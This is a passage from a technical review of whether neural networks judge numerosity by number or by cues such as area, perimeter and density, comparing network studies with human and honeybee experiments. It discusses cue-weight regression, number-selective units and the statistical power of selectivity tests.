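Zhang and Wu see the network's continued high accuracy for 1, 2 and 4 as a sign that networks generalise better for small numbers. The choice of labels offers a simpler explanation. The nearest alternatives to 4 are 2 and 6, which differ from it by half, whereas the nearest alternatives to 28 differ from it by only 7 per cent. An estimator whose errors grow in proportion to number would show the same pattern. (The paper's other main argument, a critique of number-selective units in networks trained to recognise objects, concerns internal activity.)

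Guan and Loew (2021), in *Understanding the Ability of Deep Neural Networks to Count Connected Components*, compared counting objects with counting white pixels. A network with a single layer of weighted sums learned to count white pixels from pictures containing 1,000 to 3,000 of them. On pictures with up to 10,000, its average error was about 0.09 per cent. A network that measures area can therefore generalise far beyond its training range.

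Guan and Loew trained four networks, including one with pretrained features, to count objects in 10,000 pictures of random pixels, triangles or circles. The networks miscounted when the test objects differed in size or type from the training objects. Guan and Loew suspected that the networks were using total area, so they generated new sets in which the objects always covered about 5,000 pixels in total. Networks trained on these pictures still failed on other sizes and shapes.

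Guan and Loew's experiments show that several ordinary networks fail to count connected components, but their conclusion that machine learning in general cannot learn to do so is too strong. They argue that objects can have any shape, size and position, and that one extra pixel can join two objects into one, so pictures with different answers may be almost identical. The single-pixel problem makes the task difficult for a network that compares whole pictures, but a different architecture may handle it better.

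### Separating what from where

In *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024) designed a dual-stream network based on the primate brain, where one visual pathway mainly identifies objects and another mainly represents their locations. They reasoned that a network that represents locations separately should be able to count unfamiliar objects.

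The pictures show one to five copies of a letter on a noisy grey background. The training letters are B, C, D and E, and the new letters in the tests are F, G, H and J. Some tests also change the brightness of the letters and background. In a harder version of the task, the network has to ignore up to two copies of the letter A.

The network looks at each picture through 12 glimpses, which are sharp at the centre and coarse towards the edges. It processes them as follows:

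1. One stream receives the contents of the glimpse, and the other receives only its horizontal and vertical coordinates.
2. The network joins the two streams and passes the result to a recurrent module, which keeps information from one glimpse to the next.
3. After the glimpses, a layer of 36 units produces a map of the picture, with one unit for each possible letter position. Training rewards this layer for marking the positions of the letters to be counted.
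4. A final layer reads the number from the map.

Two glimpses of identical letters could show two objects or the same one twice. The coordinates of the glimpses help to tell which, but they are not always enough because a glimpse may land between two letters.

The table compares this network with a convolutional network of similar size that processes the whole picture at once. Both learned from 100,000 pictures. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

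| Test | Convolutional | Dual-stream |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar letters and brightness | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| New brightness | 81.6% | 98.4% |
| New letters | 72.1% | 98.1% |
| New letters and brightness | 63.0% | 97.1% |
| New letters and brightness, with As to ignore | 25.5% | 95.5% |

Thompson and colleagues then removed or altered parts of the network to see which mattered. On new letters and brightness without As, accuracy fell to 48.0 per cent when they removed the coordinates and to 80.4 per cent when they removed the contents. A recurrent network that received the whole picture at every step reached only 42.9 per cent, so memory alone doesn't explain the result. When they shuffled the coordinates so that they no longer matched the contents, accuracy was 79.4 per cent.

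Thompson and colleagues also trained the ordinary convolutional network to produce the same map, which raised its accuracy on new letters and brightness from 63.0 to 90.7 per cent. Most of the dual-stream network's advantage in simple counting may therefore come from being trained on the objects' locations. The map made little difference when there were As to ignore, and the convolutional network reached only 33.6 per cent. The dual-stream network had an advantage here because they had first trained its contents stream to distinguish the letters to be counted from the As. Without this earlier training, the dual-stream network scored 42.9 per cent.

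The experimenters also solved part of the problem for the dual-stream network. In the methods Thompson and colleagues describe, a program that knows the positions of all the items chooses the glimpses and makes sure that every item gets at least one. The glimpse coordinates therefore contain a lot of information about number, which is why the network could label 80.4 per cent of the pictures correctly without seeing any letters. This information is the same for familiar and unfamiliar letters. A system that had to find the objects itself might generalise less well.

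The experiment also doesn't test whether the network can ignore area. Every letter is 5 pixels tall and 4 wide, so the total area of the letters increases with their number in both training and testing. Because brightness varies, the total amount of light is a poor cue to number, but the count of letter pixels is still a good one. The results show that the network generalises to new letters and brightness levels, but they can't be compared directly with the failures of Wu and colleagues' network when sizes changed.

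A robot that counts by visiting objects has a similar separation between images and positions. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, a network received camera images from a robot arm and signals about its joints. With a tenth of the training data and pretrained visual features, it was right 96.8 per cent of the time, against 60.6 per cent for a network that used vision alone. Without pretraining, the gap was smaller with a tenth of the data (90.1 against 75.4 per cent) and almost disappeared with all of it.

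Shuffling the joint signals so that they no longer matched the pictures hardly changed counting accuracy, which was 96.6 per cent. The experimenters conclude that the robot's body gives useful structure to learning as well as supplying information. However, the network with joint signals also had a recurrent module, while the vision-only networks either saw one picture or averaged features over several. The recurrent module might account for some of the gain.

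### Changing the loss or the readout

Alam and colleagues kept Wu and colleagues' network and training pictures but changed the loss function. The network now outputs 64 numbers instead of one score per label. Each label has its own pair of random vectors, a key and a value, which a mathematical operation combines into a target pattern. Training moves the output towards the pattern for the correct label. To read an answer, a program reverses the operation with each key and selects the label whose value it recovers best.

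The new loss raised average accuracy from 45 to 76 per cent on triangles and from 76 to 94 per cent on squares, but lowered accuracy on swapped colours from 42 to 24 per cent. On pictures of one to five rings, the network with the new loss was almost never right. For a vision transformer, the loss made little difference on triangles and squares but raised accuracy on rings from about 30 to 44 per cent.

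Alam and colleagues also examined which pixels most affected the answers. These pixels lay mainly along the objects' boundaries with the new loss and were more spread out with the standard loss. The network that responded more to boundaries did better on triangles, so sensitivity to outlines does not necessarily mean that a network estimates number from outline length.

With the new loss, the network's answers still depended on the size of the objects. After training on edge maps, the network with the standard loss overcounted objects that had been reduced in size, as Wu and colleagues had found. The network with the new loss was right about every picture of one reduced object but almost none with two or more. Alam and colleagues attribute the perfect score to undercounting.

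Other designs generalise by building more of the structure into the network. *Slot attention* divides a scene among a set of internal vectors, called slots, which compete to represent different objects. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (Krimmel, 2024) replaced the weighted average that updates each slot with a scaled weighted sum. With this change, the network separated objects better in scenes that contained more of them than the training scenes did. The task did not include reporting the number of objects, so a counter would need a further step.

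Yu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Euler Characteristics and Constructing Topological Structure Using Machine Learning Techniques*, built a topological calculation into the output of a small convolutional network. The network assigns a three-dimensional arrow to every pixel, and a fixed formula then calculates how many times the arrows across the whole picture cover all directions on a sphere. Around a solid object, the arrows can turn from pointing up inside to pointing down outside, passing through every horizontal direction along the boundary, which covers the sphere once. A larger object has a longer boundary but still covers the sphere only once. A hole covers it in the opposite sense, so the total is the number of objects minus the number of holes.

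Yu and colleagues trained the network on a single picture of a circle, with 1 as the correct answer. A version with 3,235 adjustable weights then gave the right answer for all ten evaluation pictures in 90 of 100 training runs. With an extra loss term taken from the physics of magnets, it succeeded in all 100. A version with 104 weights succeeded in 37 runs without that term and in 77 with a strong one.

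This shows that a network can generalise across shapes without vast numbers of pictures, though the method doesn't give the number of objects when they have holes. The generalisation comes mostly from the formula, since a single picture labelled 1 can't show whether the task concerns number, area or anything else. Miura and Nakada (2019), in *Neural Networks for Computing Touch Topology*, describe a related difference in computation. Their recurrent network has to update its state repeatedly to count objects or holes separately, but finding the difference between the two counts takes only local measurements at a few pixels.

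The built-in formula doesn't rule out shortcuts either. When Yu and colleagues trained the network on a single ring, for which the correct answer is 0, it learned to point all the arrows in the same direction, which gives 0 for every picture.

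## Measuring how much each cue sways a choice

A network can use number and another cue at the same time, as Wu and colleagues' network may have done with edge maps. It is therefore more useful to measure how much each cue influences a network's choices than to classify the network as either counting or ignoring number.

### From choices to weights

The method comes from *Modeling the approximate number system*, a study of how people compare dot arrays. In the usual task, a person sees two arrays and picks the one with more dots. Researchers estimate the person's Weber fraction from the ratio of the two numbers. But the size and spacing of the dots also affect the choices, so the estimate depends on how the experimenter controlled those features.

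The newer method includes size and spacing in the model, using the three independent axes of DeWind's stimulus space: number, Size and Spacing. For each axis, let $r$ be the value for the right-hand picture divided by the value for the left-hand one. The model adds up the evidence for choosing the right-hand picture,

$$x = \beta_{\text{side}} + \beta_{\text{num}}\log_2 r_{\text{num}} + \beta_{\text{size}}\log_2 r_{\text{size}} + \beta_{\text{spacing}}\log_2 r_{\text{spacing}},$$

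and converts it into a probability,

$$P(\text{right}) = \tfrac12 + (1-\gamma)\left(\Phi(x)-\tfrac12\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The term $\beta_{\text{side}}$ accounts for a tendency to choose one side, and $\gamma$ accounts for occasional random answers. The other three $\beta$ values are the weights, and a computer finds the values that best fit the observed choices.

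Suppose an observer has a weight of 2 for number and 0.5 for Size. The right-hand picture has 12 dots and the left-hand one has 8. If the pictures have equal Size and Spacing, $x$ is 1.17 and the observer chooses correctly about 88 per cent of the time (ignoring random answers). This rises to 95 per cent if the picture with more dots also has twice the Size, and falls to 75 per cent if it has half the Size.

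The weights also show which single cue would best imitate the observer. Total perimeter grows as number to the power ¾ times Size to the power ¼. An observer who compared only perimeters would therefore have a number weight three times the Size weight, and a Spacing weight of zero. For an observer who compared only total area, the number and Size weights would be equal. Each cue is a direction in a space with the three weights as its axes, and the fitted weights $\boldsymbol\beta$ form an arrow in the same space. If $\mathbf{u}$ is an arrow of length 1 in a cue's direction, the angle $\theta$ between the two follows from

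$$\cos\theta = \frac{\boldsymbol\beta\cdot\mathbf{u}}{|\boldsymbol\beta|}.$$

A small angle means the observer's choices resemble those of someone who uses that cue alone. The length of the fitted arrow measures precision, so two observers can rely on the same mixture of cues even if one makes many more mistakes.

Separating direction from precision makes experiments easier to compare. *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* applied the model to data from two common stimulus sets. People's accuracy on one set had not correlated significantly with their accuracy on the other, but the model's measures depended less than accuracy did on how the experimenters had built the pictures.

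### People and networks on the same pictures

*Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, by Testolin and colleagues (2020), used this method to compare 40 students with 144 neural networks. The pictures showed 7 to 28 white dots on black, and number, Size and Spacing each varied over a fourfold range. Each student saw 300 pairs of pictures, each pair for a quarter of a second, and chose the picture with more dots. They were right 83 per cent of the time on average.

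The networks were *deep belief networks*, which learn from unlabelled pictures. Each had two layers of units that learned to reproduce the patterns in 65,912 pictures of 5 to 32 dots. Testolin and colleagues tested them after one pass through these pictures and again after 200 passes. For each test, they trained a linear *readout*, a single layer of weighted sums, to take a network's activity for two pictures and choose the one with more dots. This training used the correct answers but did not change the network.

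The first two columns of the table give the average angles for people and networks, and the angles that three simple rules would produce. The other columns are approximate because they are calculated from these angles as if each average described a single observer. The last column gives the largest ratio of object numbers that Size and Spacing could cancel out if both favoured the wrong picture by a factor of four.

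| Observer | Angle to number | Angle to perimeter | Size weight (number = 1) | Spacing weight (number = 1) | Ratio cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8° | 18.4° | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Networks, 1 pass | 15.6° | 11.7° | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| Networks, 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Number only | 0° | 18.4° | 0 | 0 | none |
| Total perimeter only | 18.4° | 0° | 0.33 | 0 | 1.6 |
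| Total area only | 45° | 26.6° | 1 | 0 | 4 |

People's choices were closest in direction to number. The directions for number and total perimeter are only 18.4 degrees apart, so even someone who used only number would have a small angle to perimeter, as people did here. The bias in people's choices came mostly from Spacing. The average Size weight did not differ reliably from zero, although Size influenced some individuals.

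After one pass, the networks were closer to total perimeter than to number. However, their Size weight was too low for them to be measuring perimeter alone, and they also responded to Spacing. After 200 passes, they were closest to number and less biased than people. Testolin and colleagues compare this change with child development, in which the weight of number rises markedly between age four and adulthood while the weights of Size and Spacing fall somewhat.

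Part of the difference between people and the fully trained networks (10.8 versus 4.5 degrees) may be measurement error. An angle can't be negative, so random error in the fitted weights tends to raise the average. Each person judged only 300 pairs, while the researchers generated 15,200 pairs for the networks.

### What the networks learned without labels

The readout received the same training after one pass as after 200, so the improvement must come from what the network learned without labels. To see what had changed, Testolin and colleagues examined the activity of their best-performing design before the readout. They measured how much the activity differed between each pair of 27 combinations of number, Size and Spacing, and checked which cue's differences followed the same pattern.

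After one training pass, convex hull had the highest rank correlation (0.69), ahead of total perimeter (0.52) and number (0.51). After 200 passes, number and perimeter tied at 0.33 and convex hull had 0.30, so number moved up in rank even though its correlation fell. The researchers conclude that the network had learned to separate the cues. A linear readout could also recover Size more accurately after the longer training, which supports this conclusion.

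Number, Size and Spacing varied independently in the pictures, so the readout had to rely on number to match its labels well. The remaining bias reflects what it could not separate from number. The experiment therefore shows that information about number became easier to extract, but not that the networks would rely on number rather than another cue if either gave the right answer. This result doesn't conflict with the inverted curves that Kajić and Nematzadeh found, because their networks were trained on pictures where another cue worked just as well.

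### What a small angle leaves open

A network could have an angle of zero to number without counting separate objects. It could divide the squared total perimeter by the total area, which gives a value proportional to number because all the dots within a picture are the same size. It could also multiply the density of the dots by the area they are spread over. The method measures how the answers depend on the pictures, and different calculations can produce the same dependence.

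An angle also depends on how the researchers define the axes. Under the alternative definition of Size that Park describes (total perimeter times element perimeter), total perimeter lies 45 degrees from number instead of 18.4. An angle is therefore most useful for comparing observers within the same stimulus space.

Finally, a single set of weights may not show whether a network switches between cues. A network that used area for crowded pictures and number for sparse ones could have the same fitted weights as one that always blended the two. Fitting the model separately to different kinds of picture would help distinguish these networks.

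### Do people perceive number directly?

Researchers disagree about whether human judgements start from number at all. Some of the evidence that they do comes from *adaptation*, in which looking at one stimulus for a while changes how the next one appears. *Number As a Primary Perceptual Attribute* (Anobile, Cicchini and Burr, 2015) describes an experiment in which people looked at a patch of 400 dots, and a new patch then seemed to contain only about half as many dots as it did. Other basic properties, such as motion, show similar aftereffects.

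The psychologist Frank Durgin objected that people might be adapting to texture density, and suggested that experiments across the senses would be a better test. Arrighi, Togoli and Burr later ran such experiments and found two effects that texture density can't explain. A fast or slow series of tones changed how many flashes people saw, and a series of flashes at one place changed the apparent number of dots in a picture by about 30 per cent.

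Evidence for the other view comes from a 2014 experiment by Leibovich and Henik. Continuous cues explained half of the variance in people's performance, even though they had little or no correlation with number, according to MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*.

Negen (2025), in *Number blindness in human vision*, argues that people perceive density and area first and multiply them to get number. Participants had to choose the larger of two squares. In some trials the squares were plain, and in others the larger square also had proportionally more dots on it. If people perceive number and area independently, they should be able to combine the two and make fewer mistakes. With Weber fractions $w_a$ for area and $w_n$ for number, the combined Weber fraction would be

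$$w = \left(w_a^{-2} + w_n^{-2}\right)^{-1/2},$$

so two fractions of 0.10 would give about 0.07. But the dots did not help, even though the participants knew that the larger square always had more of them. The result was the same in two experiments, with 82 and 122 people.

People might see number clearly and still ignore it when judging area. Negen found that brightness influenced the area judgements, so participants did not ignore everything except the square's outline. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because brightness might affect apparent size more directly than number does.

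The dispute has limited bearing on how to judge networks. Negen points out that multiplying density by area is a valid way to calculate number, whereas a person who used total dot area as a stand-in for number would be relying on a confound. A network that multiplied density by area could be right on every picture of separate dots without perceiving number directly.

### Connecting the dots

Thin lines between dots help show whether number judgements depend on separate objects. Anobile and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues in which people compared a picture of 12 separate dots with pictures in which lines joined none, one or two pairs. Each line lowered the apparent number by about as much as removing a dot. The lines add white area and outline, so an observer who relied on either should see *more* dots.

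Burr and colleagues report that connecting 40 per cent of the dots in a moderately sparse picture lowered their apparent number by 30 per cent. With 100 dots, the reduction was 15 per cent. If the lines joined the dots in pairs, connecting 40 per cent of them would reduce the number of separate objects by 20 per cent. Connecting dots therefore lowers people's estimates, as counting separate objects predicts, but the estimates don't simply equal the number of connected pieces.

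One alternative explanation is that connected dots attract attention and leave less for the rest of the picture. Adriano and Vande Velde tested this with 19 people, who saw 14 to 20 dots and two red lines that either joined dots or ended beside them. They also had to respond to a small diamond that sometimes appeared near the lines or far from them. Participants gave lower estimates when the lines joined dots, but the lines did not affect how quickly or accurately they detected the diamond. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect as large as the known effect of connecting dots, so the experiment could have missed a small shift in attention.

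The connected-dots effect counts against the idea that people estimate number from the raw amount of detail in a picture. People could still be using density if they first separate the picture into objects, because connecting dots leaves fewer objects in the same space. Anobile, Cicchini and colleagues found in *Connecting Visual Objects Reduces Perceived Numerosity and Density* that connecting dots makes sparse pictures look less dense as well as less numerous. In dense pictures, the lines raised apparent density.

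Connected dots could also help distinguish between calculations that the angle method can't tell apart. When a thin line joins the two discs in the earlier example, the ratio of squared perimeter to area rises from 2 to about 2.6 (on the scale where one disc counts as 1), although the number of pieces falls to 1. A network that used this ratio would therefore overcount the connected discs, which is the opposite of the error people make.

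An experimenter could also account for connections by adding a fourth axis to the regression, the number of connected pieces divided by the number of dots. The weight for this axis would equal the weight for the number of dots if the network counted pieces, and would be zero if it ignored connections.

### Bees that seemed to count

Experiments with honeybees show how easily an apparent ability to count can turn out to depend on other cues. MaBouDi and colleagues trained 20 bees to choose displays with either more or fewer shapes, using pictures from an earlier study that had reported numerical abilities in bees. Each display had one to four black shapes, and the total area of the shapes was the same in every display. After training, the bees chose correctly 71 per cent of the time when tested with a new shape.

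The total length of the edges, the convex hull and the *spatial frequency* (how often light and dark alternate) all rose with number in the training pictures. The researchers therefore gave the bees two more tests:

- In one test, every display had two shapes, but some displays had more edge length, a larger convex hull and a higher spatial frequency. Bees that used only number should have had no preference, but 67.5 per cent of their choices followed these cues.
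- In the other, displays with two shapes had higher values of the same cues than displays with three. Here 63.3 per cent of choices followed the cues and went against number.

A small effect of number on the bees' choices could explain the slightly lower figure in the second test. But the difference is small compared with the uncertainty of the two averages, and the cues may not have differed by the same amount in both tests.

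MaBouDi and colleagues then built a model with nine artificial neurons. Seven respond to spatial frequency, one makes the decision and one signals reward or punishment. The model has no information about number, yet it reproduced several results from the earlier study. For instance, it treated an empty display, which has the lowest possible spatial frequency, as less than one shape. Researchers had taken the same behavior in bees as evidence that they understand zero.

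Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021) reply in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* that bees may use continuous cues and still be able to use number. MaBouDi and colleagues likewise do not claim that animals lack numerical abilities.

Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the earlier bee study, make a stronger objection in *Stimuli that fit*. They recalculated the spatial frequencies in the pictures to include the low frequencies that matter most to bees' vision. According to ScienceAlert's *Bees actually can count, new study suggests*, this made the link between spatial frequency and number much less consistent. Zanon and colleagues conclude that the bees responded to number. Their recalculation weakens the case for spatial frequency, but edge length and convex hull also differed in the two extra tests, and it is hard to see how a response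 to number alone could explain the bees' choices there.

*A numerical bias in honeybees*, a newer study, suggests that bees differ in which cues they rely on. The bees learned to tell two items from four while either the total area and perimeter or the convex hull also varied with number. In later tests, most relied mainly on number, but some switched between cues and favoured the non-numerical ones when these conflicted with number. An average over all the bees would have hidden this difference.

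### Judging networks by the same standard

Only 5 of the 40 people in the experiment by Testolin and colleagues showed no measurable influence of Size or Spacing, so almost everyone would fail a test for judging number that allowed no influence from other cues. It makes more sense to ask how large the influence is and when it changes the answer. According to the rough figures in the table, Size and Spacing at their most misleading could make a person choose 10 dots over 13, but not over 15. An observer who used only total area could choose 10 dots over 28.

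A network with a small bias can therefore still judge mainly by number, although a bias similar to people's doesn't show that the network works the way they do.

Weights also help to explain why a transfer test can make similar networks look very different. When total circumference is constant, Size falls as the cube of the number of circles. If Spacing has no influence, the evidence in a comparison is then proportional to

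$$\beta_{\text{num}} - 3\beta_{\text{size}}.$$

A network whose Size weight is 0.30 times its number weight would still tend to choose the picture with more circles, while one with a ratio of 0.36 would tend to choose the picture with fewer. When total area is constant, Size is only inversely proportional to number, so both networks would choose correctly more often than not.

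## Looking for number inside the network

Regression weights describe what a network's answers depend on, but different calculations can give the same answers. Researchers have therefore also recorded the activity of units inside networks, looking for ones that respond to the number of objects regardless of how the objects look. Neuroscientists had already found such neurons in animals that had never learned a number task.

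Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, applied the neuroscientists' test to a network trained only to recognise objects. The network had eight convolutional layers, learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and labelled 49.9 per cent of new photographs correctly. The researchers then removed the layers that produce the label, showed the network pictures of dots, and recorded the responses of the 37,632 units in the last remaining layer.

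### A test for number-selective units

The pictures showed the same 16 numbers of items, from 1 to 30, that Zhang and Wu later used to train a network, and they came from the same three kinds of stimulus set:

- *Standard* pictures show dots with a radius of about 7 pixels.
- *Area and density* pictures keep the total dot area at 1,200 pixels and the average distance between dots at 90 to 100 pixels.
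- *Shape and convex hull* pictures mix circles, rectangles, ellipses and triangles. With more than four items, the convex hull is a pentagon with a constant perimeter.

Nasr and colleagues made seven pictures for each combination of number and set, or 336 in all. For each unit, they ran a two-way *analysis of variance*, which splits the unit's response to a picture into parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + (\alpha\beta)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}.$$

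Here $y_{ijk}$ is the response to picture $k$ with number $i$ from set $j$, and $\mu$ is the unit's overall average. The term $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the number, $\beta_j$ is the effect of the stimulus set, and $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$ is their interaction, which is present if the effect of number differs between sets. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{ijk}$, is the variation among pictures with the same number and set. The analysis compares each effect with this variation and gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the effect did not exist.

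A unit counted as *number-selective* if the p-value was below 0.01 for number but not for stimulus set or the interaction between the two. Of the units tested, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) were number-selective. Each responded most to one preferred number and less to numbers further away. Small numbers were the most common preferences, with 1,110 units preferring 1 and 19 preferring 22. The response curves were wider for larger numbers but about equally wide on a logarithmic scale, as Weber's law would suggest. They closely resembled the response curves of neurons in monkeys.

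The analysis itself produces part of this pattern. A unit's preferred number is the one with the highest average response, so a curve averaged over units with the same preference must peak there, even if the responses are random. The gradual decline on both sides of the peak is better evidence, because random responses would not be similar for neighbouring numbers.

The selective units also carried usable information. Nasr and colleagues trained a small network on the units' activity to judge whether two pictures showed the same number of items. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, they generated the training and test pictures by similar rules, so this was an in-distribution test.

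Total outline length is a possible confound, because Nasr and colleagues don't describe holding it constant in any of the sets. The table gives approximate lengths in pixels for the two sets of dots, calculated from their radius and total area.

| Number of dots | Standard: total area | Standard: total circumference | Area and density: total area | Area and density: total circumference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
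| 1 | 154 | 44 | 1,200 | 123 |
| 4 | 616 | 176 | 1,200 | 246 |
| 8 | 1,232 | 352 | 1,200 | 347 |
| 16 | 2,463 | 704 | 1,200 | 491 |
| 30 | 4,618 | 1,319 | 1,200 | 673 |

Total circumference rises with number in both sets, but at different rates. A unit that tracked circumference precisely would fail the test, because its response to a given number would differ between the sets. A unit that tracked it only loosely could pass if there were too few pictures to detect the difference.

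### Why a small sample cannot show invariance

*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* repeats the analysis with more pictures. With 20 pictures per combination instead of seven, only about 2 per cent of the units were still number-selective, and with 80, none were. Zhang and Wu conclude that the object-recognition network has no number sense, and that the original result came from using far fewer pictures than there were units.

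Nasr and colleagues found that 3,601 of the network's 37,632 units appeared to respond to number. If none did, about 376 would still pass a threshold of 0.01 by chance. That is only a tenth as many as they found, so most of the 3,601 probably did respond to something that varied with number.

The weaker part of the test is the requirement to find *no* effect of stimulus set. A p-value above 0.01 can mean that the set makes no difference to the unit, or that there are too few pictures to detect the difference. Suppose one of the three sets raises a unit's average response by 0.3 standard deviations, relative to the variation among pictures of the same combination. With seven pictures per combination, the test would miss this effect in about 61 per cent of such units. It would miss 7 per cent with 20 pictures and almost none with 80. (These figures assume normally distributed responses and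 the same increase at every number.)

The strict threshold makes this problem worse. A threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05 makes it harder for a unit to show an effect of number, but easier for it to pass as unaffected by the stimulus set.

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because the test can then reject a unit for a trivial effect. With 80 pictures per combination, it would detect a stimulus-set effect of only a tenth of a standard deviation about half the time. Zhang and Wu's result therefore suggests that the stimulus set affected the units at least slightly, but the units may still have carried information about number. Most people would fail such a strict test too, because Size and Spacing slightly influence their choices. The size of each effect would be more informative than the number of units that pass.

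In the network that Zhang and Wu trained on number, about 60 per cent of units were still number-selective even with a large sample of 100 pictures per combination. But the network's accuracy fell sharply when object sizes varied more than in training, so having many number-selective units doesn't guarantee that a network generalises.

Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, used 600 pictures showing 0 to 4 items and found that 10.47 per cent of units were number-selective. If they divided the pictures evenly, there were 40 for each combination of number and stimulus set, which seems to contradict Zhang and Wu's result. But their test was less sensitive to an overall effect of stimulus set because, with only five numbers, each set contained 200 pictures, compared with 320 in Zhang and Wu's test with 20 per combination. It also included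 blank pictures, which have no dots to differ in size or spacing.

A unit that distinguishes 4 dots from 20 might also respond more strongly to something the experimenters never showed it, such as a texture or part of an object in photographs. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) makes a similar argument about brain areas that seem to specialise in, for example, faces. Experiments that compare only a few kinds of picture cannot establish what an area is selective for.

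### Number signals in untrained networks

Zhang and Wu also tested the same network design with random, untrained weights. With seven pictures per combination, 12.8 per cent of its units were number-selective, more than in the trained network. They considered this absurd and took it as further evidence that the method was flawed.

In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Kim, Jang and colleagues also found number-selective units in networks with random weights, but drew the opposite conclusion, that a sense of number can arise without any learning. If so, this could help explain why some newborn animals respond to number.

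Three comparisons found more number-selective units without training than after training on photographs:

| Comparison | Numbers shown | Trained on photographs | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues (trained), Zhang and Wu (untrained) | 1 to 30 | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| Nasr and Nieder | 0 to 4 | 10.47% | 16.91% |
| Cho and colleagues | 1 to 30 | 5.7% | 7.7% |

Units can therefore pass the test without the network having learned to recognise objects, so the share of selective units is a poor measure of what a network has learned. The selectivity can still be real, because random filters respond to contrast, and Park and Huber's untrained model showed that sums of such responses can follow number. Nasr and Nieder also found that the selective units' average responses were much more variable in the untrained network, and that their preferred numbers were concentrated at the extremes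 of the range.

Kim and colleagues propose an explanation for how random connections produce a preferred number. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), the selective units combine units in earlier layers whose activity steadily rises or falls with number. For example, suppose that a rising unit responds with $\sqrt{N}$ to $N$ dots and a falling unit with $30 - N$. A later unit with the response

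$$4\sqrt{N} + (30 - N)$$

gives 33 for one dot, 34 for four, 33 for nine and 30 for sixteen, so its preferred number is four. If the weight on the rising unit is 6 instead of 4, the preferred number is nine. Random weights would thus create units with many different preferences.

However, the rising unit could be tracking total circumference instead of number, since total circumference is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ when total area is constant. The later unit would then have a preferred number in that stimulus set, but that number could change in another set.

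Nasr and colleagues had argued that their network didn't need such rising and falling units. When they silenced these units, the tuning of the other number-selective units hardly changed. But they looked for rising and falling units only among those that had passed the test for number selectivity. A unit whose response rose with area and differed between stimulus sets would have failed that test and stayed active. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the selective units get their tuning from units that follow area.

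Kim and colleagues' number-comparison test is stronger evidence than a count of selective units. KAIST Breakthroughs reports that the responses of the untrained network's selective units supported correct comparisons even when total area or item size conflicted with number. This counts against area as the only cue, but the set with more dots can have a larger total circumference even when its total area is smaller. For example, 20 dots with a total area of 1,000 square pixels have a total circumference of about 501 pixels, while 10 dots with a total area of 1,500 square pixels have a total circumference of about 434 pixels.

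Training does seem to matter for some signals spread across many units. In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023) studied the 1,000 output units of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. As the number of objects in a picture rose from one to seven, the units' average activity increased and their responses varied less from picture to picture. Both trends held when the objects' total area was roughly constant. For mosaics of photographs, the pattern appeared only in the trained network. The pattern also appeared for patches of random noise when their total area was matched, so the network didn't have to recognise the objects.

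### When number and proportion conflict

Cho and colleagues tested what training adds by comparing versions of AlexNet with random weights to versions trained on photographs. A classifier used the activity of 256 number-selective units to choose the picture with more dots. Training the network raised the classifier's accuracy only from 84.5 to 85.4 per cent. With other dot and background colours, training raised accuracy by up to 6.4 percentage points.

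A harder task produced a larger difference. The pictures now contained both black and white dots, and a new classifier had to choose the picture with the higher *proportion* of white dots. In some pairs that picture had fewer white dots, such as 4 out of 6 compared with 6 out of 12. Children find these pairs difficult too, and get better at them with age.

| Picture with the higher proportion has | Untrained AlexNet | Trained AlexNet |
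|---|---|---|
| More white dots | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Fewer white dots | 49.9% | 60.6% |

The untrained network's classifier seems to have picked up some information about proportion, with number biasing it towards the wrong answers in the second row. Its 49.9 per cent is at chance level, but it did much better when the two cues agreed, so it was not simply guessing. If it had relied only on the number of white dots, it would have scored 100 per cent in the first row and zero in the second.

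Cho and colleagues tested 11 other network designs, and training improved accuracy on the conflicting pairs in all of them. The gain was 2.5 points for one network and 55 for another, and a trained vision transformer reached 95.0 per cent. AlexNet is therefore one of the weaker examples of what training can do.

Proportion is a different cue from area, and the 49.9 per cent measures how well the network can ignore number when asked about proportion. Cho and colleagues also tested whether the networks could ignore proportion when asked which of two pictures had more dots, using pairs that differed by a single dot. The untrained AlexNet was right 57.4 per cent of the time when proportion agreed with number and 58.4 per cent when it conflicted. The trained network was right 71.3 and 68.1 per cent of the time. Proportion therefore had little influence on judgements of number in either network,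 although training made these fine comparisons more accurate.

### Subspace angle and overlap

To explain the effect of training, Cho and colleagues looked at the activity of a whole layer. The layer they recorded in AlexNet has 43,264 units, so its response to a picture is a point in a space with 43,264 dimensions. They averaged the responses to all pictures with the same number of dots and found the direction in which these averages varied most. They did the same for proportion. In AlexNet, a line captured most of the variation with number, and a plane captured most of the variation with proportion.

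The *principal angle* $\theta$ is the smallest angle between these two subspaces. (It is unrelated to the angle between cue weights that Testolin and colleagues used.) If the columns of the matrices $V_N$ and $V_P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspaces for number and proportion, then

$$\cos\theta = \sigma_{\max}(V_N^{\mathsf T} V_P),$$

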